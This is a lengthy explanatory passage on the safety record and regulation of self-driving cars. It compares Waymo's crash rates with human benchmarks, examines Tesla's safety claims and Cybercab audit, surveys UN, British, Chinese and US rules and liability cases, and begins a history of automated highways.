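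The average driver's car is also older than Waymo's. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that tested whether this explains the difference. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars probably don't explain most of the gap. The study is not fully independent, because the insurer Swiss Re led it in collaboration with Waymo.

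### The IIHS study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently checked Waymo's safety for IIHS. Waymo adds estimated unreported crashes to the human total, whereas the IIHS researchers removed minor crashes from the driverless total.

The analysis started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The analysis then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. That left 736 with a usable description.

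Three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They disregarded the cost of sensors, since a slight knock can break an expensive one. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any case where they didn't. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

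The choice of filter makes a great difference, as the study's own counts show.

| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is not a fair comparison because police never hear about many of human drivers' minor crashes. But the gap between the rows shows how much the comparison depends on the researchers' judgement.

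Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the rest. They concluded that their method probably overstated how many crashes reached the police. But those percentages work out to about 180 crashes with such signs, more than the 159 they counted. Police can attend a crash without filing a report, so this doesn't prove that the count was too low. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave a reduction of about 64 per cent.

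Waymo's cars were in crashes with injuries 81 per cent less often than human drivers. Part of that difference is because the cars are often empty, and 31 of the 64 that crashed had nobody inside. Someone was hurt or the severity was unknown in 45 per cent of the crashes with an occupied Waymo, compared with 19 per cent with an empty one. If the rate for empty cars had matched the rate for occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 74 per cent. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set them off show a similar reduction.

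Empty trips also add traffic, which could offset some of the safety benefit. At Waymo's reported rates, its taxis would have to drive more than five and a half miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased. Taxi trips that replace train trips, or that people would not otherwise have taken, add some risk.

### Why San Francisco and Austin look different

The IIHS results vary widely from city to city.

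| City | Driverless Waymo miles | Crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result is very weak evidence because it is based on only two crashes. Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with far fewer injury crashes than expected from its benchmark.

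In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Some of the difference arises because the IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, the reduction grew to 76 per cent.

The human benchmarks also differ, mainly in San Francisco. In Phoenix, the IIHS study found 1.33 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's 32 per cent correction would raise that to 1.96, almost the same as Waymo's own benchmark of 1.95. The two benchmarks also agree closely in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, however, the same correction would raise the IIHS figure only from 1.27 to 1.87, while Waymo uses 6.71.

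Location probably explains much of the difference. Teoh and colleagues used mileage for the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco itself. Waymo's benchmark gives the most weight to the streets its cars use most, which tend to be in dense areas with more crashes. That method seems fairer, but a benchmark more than three times as high should still be checked independently.

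More than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts across all five areas are in the Bay Area. Leaving the Bay Area out reduces the overall improvement from 82 to 73 per cent, so Waymo's cars would still look much safer than human drivers even if its San Francisco benchmark were badly wrong.

The Phoenix figure in the IIHS study may be slightly biased in Waymo's favor for another reason. Arizona drivers must report a crash that causes $300 of damage, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000, so the human count in Phoenix probably includes more minor crashes.

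### Who hit whom, and the deaths so far

Crash rates don't show what a Waymo was doing when it crashed. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in 12 more, a vehicle or cyclist ran into a moving Waymo. Apart from a freeway crash in which the stopped Waymo was not hit, only four of the remaining six seemed to involve mixed or unclear responsibility.

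Waymo supplied these descriptions and has an interest in how they read. They also can't show whether a human driver in the Waymo's place would have avoided the crash, for example by braking less suddenly. The IIHS study is somewhat reassuring on this point. It found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they hit human drivers' cars, although with only 13 such crashes the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

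At least two fatal crashes have involved empty driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including a Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit him and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

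A more recent crash could have added to that number. On 16 November 2026, a fast-moving car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, and the car's driver went to hospital in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are probably fewer than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles on surface streets, which would mean about six over Waymo's mileage. If six were the true average, two or fewer would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the customary 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. With one more fatal crash, the relevant probability would be that of three or fewer, which is 15 per cent.

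Waymo agrees that its cars have driven too few miles for a separate statistical test of deaths. It has also simulated its cars in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent of collisions when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that human drivers already have, but it cannot reveal new dangers that only a driverless car would create.

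### Freeways, snow and other companies

Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study covers freeways. Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and it stopped driving on freeways in November 2026 after its cars entered closed lanes. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on freeways, where a car has to see much farther ahead and an error at 65 mph does far more damage.

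The figures also don't show how well Waymo's cars would drive in snow, which can hide lane markings and lengthen braking distances. None of the five areas gets much snow, so both the human and the Waymo crash rates come from roads that are nearly always clear of it.

The results do not apply to other companies either. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes in the IIHS study that people would probably or possibly have reported, compared with Waymo's 64, but without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell which company had the higher rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does not need mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types for all companies that file reports, but a company with a reassuring mix could still have a high crash rate.

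Understanding AI counted five injury crashes reported by the robotaxi company Zoox and two by May Mobility, which runs automated shuttles, between August 2025 and March 2026. Several of these vehicles had a human supervisor on board. In one May Mobility crash, the safety driver fell asleep, his hand on the steering wheel kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant.

China's Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, which would be enough to measure its injury rate quite precisely. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and censors remove posts about robotaxis' problems, according to Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted by Understanding AI.

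### Partial automation and automatic emergency braking

None of this evidence applies to cars with partial automation (Level 2), which a person has to supervise, because Waymo's crash rate is for cars operating without a driver. A Level 2 car's crash rate depends on both the system and the person supervising it.

Automatic emergency braking has the best evidence of a safety benefit in ordinary cars. It reduces how often a car runs into the back of another by about 50 per cent, a figure Waymo cites and IIHS research supports. Such crashes are about a quarter of the total, so a car with emergency braking should have roughly one-eighth fewer crashes overall.

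Researchers have not found a comparable benefit from partial automation. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation to emergency braking and other crash-avoidance features prevented more crashes.

These studies could have missed a modest benefit from partial automation. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways, where people mostly use these systems. If partial automation halved the crash risk there and drivers used it for half of their freeway miles, it would prevent only about 5 or 6 per cent of all their crashes. Researchers also have to separate this small effect from the larger effect of emergency braking, which cars with partial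 automation usually have as well. Claims records don't normally show whether the automation was on.

The difference between emergency braking and partial automation makes sense, though. Emergency braking adds a second check while the driver carries on as before. Partial automation takes over the steering, which may prevent some lane drifting, but it also makes drivers more likely to look away, so the two effects could roughly cancel out.

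### Tesla's claim to be ten times safer

Elon Musk and other Tesla executives have said that Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, is up to ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters investigated the figure in 2026 and found serious flaws in it, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*.

The largest flaw is the definition of a crash. Tesla compared crashes in which an airbag deployed in its own cars with all crashes in the United States, including minor ones. According to the IIHS study, human drivers in Phoenix and Los Angeles have 4.0 to 4.6 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for crashes in which the driver's own airbag deploys is 0.9 to 1.0 per million miles. Under Tesla's method, an average driver in either city would appear four or five times safer than average. If the same ratio applied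 to Tesla's figure, "ten times safer" would shrink to two to two and a half times safer.

Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. As a rough guide to the effect of vehicle age, the insurance study of Waymo's cars implies that drivers of recent models had about 14 per cent fewer property damage claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Age therefore affects the comparison, but much less than the definition of a crash does.

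Road type can have a larger effect. Suppose drivers have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 4 on other roads. Someone who does 80 per cent of their driving on motorways will have 1.6 crashes per million miles, while someone who does 30 per cent will have 3.1. The first driver looks nearly twice as safe without being any better at driving. A fair comparison would separate motorways from city streets and allow for people switching the system off when the weather or traffic gets difficult.

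Even a sound comparison of crash rates would not measure how safely the car drives itself, because a driver corrects its mistakes. If drivers catch 99 per cent of the system's dangerous errors, the car would crash a hundred times as often without a driver.

None of this shows that Full Self-Driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving. An attentive driver with a capable system might well be safer than either alone. Tesla could test this by comparing crashes of equal severity in the same models, on the same types of road, with the system on and off. Drivers would still choose when to use the system, which could bias the result, but the comparison would be far more informative than Tesla's current claim.

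Carscoops reports that a Tesla policy manager has already told Swedish regulators the system could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those figures assume that Teslas using the system replace every vehicle in the United States. Saving 32,000 lives would prevent about seven-eighths of the deaths on American roads in 2025, many of which were of motorcyclists and pedestrians. Airbag crashes in Teslas are poor evidence for a reduction that large. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the crash data behind them.

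### What is known about Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service, which began in Austin in 2025. Its passengers do not supervise the car, so the service needs separate evidence. The fleet is small, at about 1,000 vehicles according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which opened a review of a petition in October. The petitioner alleged that the cars speed in school zones and supplied three videos. NHTSA listed no crashes in the file and had not yet decided whether to investigate.

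Tesla reported two crashes with injuries in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. The company redacts the descriptions in its reports to NHTSA, so outsiders can't tell what the cars were doing or who was responsible.

The significance of seven months without an injury crash depends on how far the fleet drove. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet there would need to drive about 0.9 million miles (2.996 ÷ 3.25) without an injury crash to show that it was safer than human drivers. The lower human rate in the IIHS study would raise that to 2.1 million. Starting the count in August also excludes the two crashes in July, which would roughly double both distances if included. Tesla has not published enough detail about its driverless mileage for anyone else to do the calculation.

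## How the law decides what a vehicle may do on its own

Crash records can show how an automated car compares with human drivers, but lawmakers have to decide how well it must compare before it goes on the road. They also have to decide who checks the company's evidence and who pays when the car makes a mistake.

### Four standards of safety

| Standard | What the car must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
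| Better than the average driver | Crash less often than people do on the same roads | The average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers |
| As good as a careful and competent driver | Drive at least as well as a sober, attentive person | Nobody knows how often such people crash |
| Free of unreasonable risk | Pose no danger that the maker should have removed | The standard contains no number |
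| Far safer than humans | Crash several times less often than people do | It keeps out cars that would already save lives |

An automated car can be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than most drivers. Suppose that drunk, exhausted and reckless people do a tenth of all driving and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. If the average is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's human benchmark, the rate for everyone else is about 2.0. An automated fleet with a rate of 3.5 would beat the average but crash far more often than a typical sober driver.

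British courts have long judged whether driving was careless by asking what a careful and competent driver would have done at that place and moment. This test requires no crash statistics. A car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off fails it even if the car hits nobody and has an excellent overall safety record.

The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes. American recall law uses the same idea, so a company may have to fix a danger before anyone gets hurt. For example, Waymo recalled its software over school buses although it knew of no collisions. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how likely and severe the harm is and how easily the maker could prevent it, and experts can disagree in good faith about all three.

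### The case for releasing cars early

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves estimated how waiting for much safer automated cars would affect road deaths in the United States. They compared three policies, which would allow the cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average driver. Across hundreds of possible futures, the 10 per cent policy never led to more deaths in the long run than waiting did, and in some it saved more than half a million lives.

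The reasoning rests on a simple product:

lives saved in a year = D × s × i

Here *D* is the number of deaths if people did all the driving, *s* is the automated cars' share of all miles, and *i* is how much safer they are than people. The next table compares the policies using invented figures. *D* stays at 36,640, the American total for 2025, and the automated cars' share grows by two percentage points a year after release. The cars start 10 per cent safer than people and improve by eight percentage points a year until they are 90 per cent safer.

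| Policy | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Release the cars now, at 10 per cent safer | 294,000 |
| Wait ten years and release them at 90 per cent safer | 138,000 |
| Release them now, withdraw them after five years because of public anger, and start again ten years later at 90 per cent safer | 83,000 |

Early release saves only about 23,000 lives in the first ten years. Most of its advantage comes in later decades, when the cars have had ten more years to spread. The result therefore depends on whether the cars keep improving and the public keeps accepting them. In the last row, early release does worse than waiting because it sets adoption back by five years.

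The 10 per cent policy also assumes that a regulator can tell when a car is 10 per cent safer than a human driver. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing a difference of that size in deaths would take about 50 billion miles of driving. A regulator who allowed cars at that threshold would therefore be relying on less severe crashes and on simulation, and might allow cars that were less safe than human drivers. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is far larger than 10 per cent, which has made the choice less difficult.

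Total deaths can also fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30 per cent, but the risk to pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use the cars, would rise by 50 per cent. For this reason, the safety engineer Philip Koopman has argued that automated cars must not only be safer on average but also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

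Waymo's crash data show no sign of such a shift for pedestrians in general, but they are weak evidence about smaller groups, such as children getting off school buses or workers behind traffic cones. A regulator can guard against this by requiring both better overall safety and acceptable behaviour around each group. That seems a better response than delaying every car until it is nearly perfect.

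### How much safety people ask for

Surveys suggest that the public wants self-driving cars to be more than slightly safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked people in China what risk of death they would accept, and found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe, which means 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths.

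One reason is that most people consider themselves better than average at driving. Nees (2019) found that people rated themselves safer than the average driver and wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they were. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found the same overconfidence in the United States and argued that it raises the level of safety people demand. Some of these people must be wrong about their driving, but a sober, experienced driver has good reason to refuse a self-driving car that is only as safe as the average driver.

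Waymo's injury-crash rate is 5.6 times lower than its benchmark. An equal reduction in deaths would satisfy Liu and colleagues' respondents, but nobody has driven far enough to show one. Survey answers are also a weak guide to behaviour, because people who demand near-perfection on a questionnaire may still take a robotaxi when it is convenient. The surveys are better evidence of how people might react to a widely reported death, and much of the RAND argument depends on that reaction.

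### Approval before sale and the UN rules

Under type approval, a public authority examines a design and the evidence for it before the maker may sell the vehicle. The European Union uses this system, and countries that belong to a 1958 UN agreement can recognise one another's approvals.

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries in a 1958 agreement and covers buses and lorries as well as cars. The other, a global technical regulation with similar content, is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States.

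Neither version of the UN rules binds carmakers by itself yet. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation 185 to member countries on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had forecast that the rules would take effect in about a month. The global version relies on each country to write it into national law, and a country that cannot must explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

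The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the requirements as they stood in the January draft. To get approval for a car that drives itself on motorways, for example, a carmaker must have a safety management system, meaning the people, procedures and records it uses to find and fix dangers from development until the cars leave service. Internal and external auditors check this system periodically. Such an audit might have revealed that Uber's managers rarely reviewed the recordings of their test operators before the Tempe crash.

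The carmaker also has to write a safety case that specifies the car's operational design domain and identifies the hazards there. If lane closures are a hazard, the carmaker must give evidence that the car can recognise and avoid them. The evidence can come from simulation, a test track and public roads, but the carmaker has to show that its simulations are realistic enough to trust. For example, ten thousand simulated roadworks are weak evidence if every cone is upright, clean and in a straight line. The authority may also ask for demonstrations and further tests.

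Once the cars are on sale, the company must monitor them, report dangerous events to the authorities and revise its account of the hazards based on what it learns. Under such a rule, Waymo's six drives into roadworks in Phoenix in April 2026 would have counted against any claim in its safety case that the cars recognised closed lanes. The cars must also carry a recorder that stores data on the system's performance in a standard format that investigators can retrieve.

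The draft sets no maximum crash rate. It imposes general duties, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft also combines two of the standards in the table by requiring a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

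Regulators have not agreed how to measure that human driver's performance. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each company choose a method and explain it, with no method presumed better than another. A company might use crash data from a suitable group of drivers or a mathematical model of one driver, as UN Regulation 157 does. Working out which collisions a competent driver could prevent is still a research topic, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

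This flexibility lets the same rules cover a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry. But a company writes the argument for its own product, so the authority needs enough expertise to find what is missing. Two authorities could also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

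### Britain and China

Britain passed its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, before the UN finished its rules. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it. The safety principles used for these decisions must be designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and it commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information it should have disclosed.

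The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car drives itself. A carmaker could break the law with a misleading name or advertisement for a Level 2 system. The authorisation scheme still needs detailed regulations, and in June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for putting the full Act into effect.

China tightened its control of supervised cars after a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in March 2025, killing three students. The driver-assistance system had been on until seconds before the impact. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what such systems can do and not to use customers to test unfinished software. That September, it published a draft of a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which required cars to check the driver's hands and gaze. The standard was due to apply to new models from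 January 2027.

China has approved Level 3 vehicles model by model. In December 2025 it approved two, one from Changan for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h (31 mph) and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand for certain Beijing motorways at up to 80 km/h (50 mph). Only designated companies, not private buyers, could operate them with the Level 3 system on. This limits the harm from a mistake and gives the government data from a few known roads before it decides whether to allow wider use.

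China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country is also preparing national rules, based on the UN text but more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers do not need approval before they sell a car. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the maker certifies that its vehicle meets them, and the agency investigates if it has doubts. It can also seek a recall when a car meets every standard but has a dangerous defect.

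These standards cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well an automated system drives. A company that adds driverless software to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, as Waymo has done, therefore doesn't need federal approval for the software.

Much of what NHTSA knows about such cars comes from the crash reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order of 2021. The order covers only the more serious crashes involving Level 2 systems. A 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report severe crashes and stopped requiring reports of some minor ones. The government presented the changes as a way to "spend less time on unnecessary process", as quoted in Future Transport News' *Trump administration introduces new US automated vehicle framework*.

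States decide who may drive on their roads and under what traffic laws. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing and for commercial use, and another from its utilities commission to charge passengers. Texas long allowed driverless cars with few formalities, but a state authorisation scheme took effect there in 2026.

States can use permits to restrict vehicles much faster than federal regulators can investigate them. California barred Waymo from its freeways two days after three of the company's cars entered closed lanes. NHTSA opened its investigation of how Tesla's supervised system performs in poor visibility in October 2024, and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that it was still asking the company for information in July 2026. Some of that delay is reasonable because a recall covers the whole country and needs stronger evidence,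 but the cars stay on the road in the meantime.

### Brake pedals and driving tests for software

Some federal standards assume that a person will drive. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot pedal. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop this requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. They would still have to stop within the same distances, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. This is sensible, since the standard exists to make the car stop, and a pedal nobody can use doesn't help it do so. The proposal has no legal effect until NHTSA issues a final rule.

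The agency is separately working on tests of how automated cars drive, because good brakes don't help if the software never applies them. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and measure performance in each, Claims Journal reports. A competency might be stopping for a school bus or obeying a police officer's hand signals. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

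That schedule looks tight. The agency has not yet published the advance notice asking for comments, and it must then write a proposal and a final rule. It is also paying for a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency announced the consortium in July 2026, so three full years of work would end after the term does.

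American law requires safety standards to be objective, so that a carmaker can know for certain whether its car passes. That makes them fairer and harder to evade than a safety case, which is a written argument that the car is safe, but a fixed test only covers situations its designers thought of. For example, Ford's Mach-E did well in braking tests run at much lower speeds than those of its two fatal crashes. The UN approach requires companies to look for unforeseen hazards but is harder to enforce consistently. A regulator could use both, with fixed tests as a minimum and a safety case for everything else.

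On 3 September 2026 the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy that brings these plans together. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, by the lawyer Kara Fischer (2026), says the strategy creates no obligations and leaves the division between federal and state powers unchanged. Fischer notes that those powers overlap when a traffic violation under state law is also evidence of a federal safety defect. According to Sidley, a bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would go further and aims to replace the differing state rules with a federal framework.

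### The Cybercab audit

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin on the day the strategy came out. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind that certification the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is considering how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards did not apply to the car, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026).

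A company whose vehicle doesn't meet the standards can apply for an exemption. Amazon-owned Zoox certified its own robotaxi without manual controls in 2022, and NHTSA questioned it in much the same way. After disputing this for about two years, Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA granted one in July 2026, allowing Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

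That limit would be a serious obstacle for Tesla, which wants to build millions of Cybercabs. Tesla says the car already complies and needs no exemption. It may also be counting on NHTSA to change the standards before the audit ends. But the agency has said that "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes rewriting them.

On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which it had to answer under oath. One concerns the rule that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". Another concerns whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it did, removing them later could break the law against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October, but its public filing is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety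 Standards*.

Outsiders therefore can't judge Tesla's argument. The company might have a defensible reading of rules that weren't written for such a car. But the audit concerns equipment, so even a clear win for Tesla would not show that the Cybercab drives safely.

The legal position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted by the UN forum; countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
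| UN global technical regulation | Adopted by the UN forum; binding only where a country writes it into national law |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, but the government's target for the full scheme is the second half of 2027 |
| US requirement for a foot brake | Law |
| US removal of that requirement for driverless vehicles | Proposal |
| US crash reporting under the Standing General Order | In force |
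| Zoox's exemption | In force, temporary |
| US tests of behavioral competencies | Planned |
| US national strategy | Policy, with no binding rules |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Bill in Congress |

### Who answers for a crash

The driver is legally responsible for a vehicle with no automation or partial automation (Level 2). The same principle applied to the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. However, a manufacturer can still be held liable in a civil case when the driver is at fault, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

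In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car went through a junction at the end of the road at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

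Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had allowed Autopilot to work on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers poorly and encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla.

The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. More than four-fifths of that total reflects the jury's view of Tesla's conduct rather than its share of the harm. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

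Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. The company had said it would appeal. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and a different jury might have given more weight to the fact that McGee was pressing the accelerator. But it shows that a company may be held liable even if it warned drivers to keep watching the road, if it could have foreseen that they would ignore the warning. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Tesla has settled other cases, including one over a deadly crash involving Full Self-Driving. Because those cases were settled, they leave such questions of liability undecided.

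The manufacturer often holds the evidence in these cases. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that an expert for the Benavides plaintiffs had recovered crash data from the car after Tesla said it could not find the data. The recorder that the UN rules require should make such disputes rarer, but those rules do not cover Level 2 cars.

At Level 3, responsibility can shift within seconds. Britain's Act deals with this by creating the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in the driving seat of an authorised car while it drives itself. If our commuter is answering email when her car runs a red light, she commits no offence, because the law does not hold her responsible for how it drives. The company that took responsibility for the car answers to the regulator.

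She must still be fit to drive and able to take over, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car. If the car issues a take-over request, her protection ends when she takes control or when the time allowed runs out. The protection does not apply in a Level 2 car, even one that steers without her hands on the wheel. A driver who confuses the two kinds of car could therefore be prosecuted for doing something in a Level 2 car that is legal in the other kind.

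People injured by an automated car should not have to wait for compensation while lawyers argue about its software. Under an earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

In driverless operation (Level 4), the passenger has no driving duties, and responsibility falls on companies. Shenzhen's 2022 rules make the owner or manager liable when a car with no driver is at fault in a crash, but let them claim against the maker if a defect caused it. In the United States, victims generally have to sue the operator or manufacturer under ordinary state law. Police have had trouble ticketing these cars because there is no driver to give the ticket to. Since July 2026, California has let officers send a notice of the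 violation to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend the company's permit.

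## Why some transport inventions never reached mass use

Even if a new kind of vehicle is legal, it won't reach mass use unless people want it, can afford it and have somewhere to use it. Engineers have built working cars that steered themselves along a wire, pods that took passengers straight to their stop, and flying cars, but few people ever used them.

### Automated highways: a lane that nobody could use yet

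General Motors (GM) presented driverless cars as the future at the 1939 World's Fair in New York. In 1957 the electronics company RCA and the state of Nebraska buried detector circuits in a 400-foot strip of highway outside Lincoln, and GM supplied cars that could receive their signals. The next year, at its technical centre in Michigan, GM ran a car along a buried cable with nobody steering. Its engineers imagined drivers reading the newspaper and drinking coffee on the new interstate highways, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998).

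Congress revived the idea in 1991, when it told the Department of Transportation to have an automated road or test track running by 1997. The department gave the project about a tenth of its research and development budget for intelligent transport systems. In 1994 it formed a consortium of nine organisations, including GM, Lockheed Martin and the University of California at Berkeley, with a planned federal budget of about $20 million a year for seven years. The aim was to have the public using automated highways by 2020, according to Government Technology.

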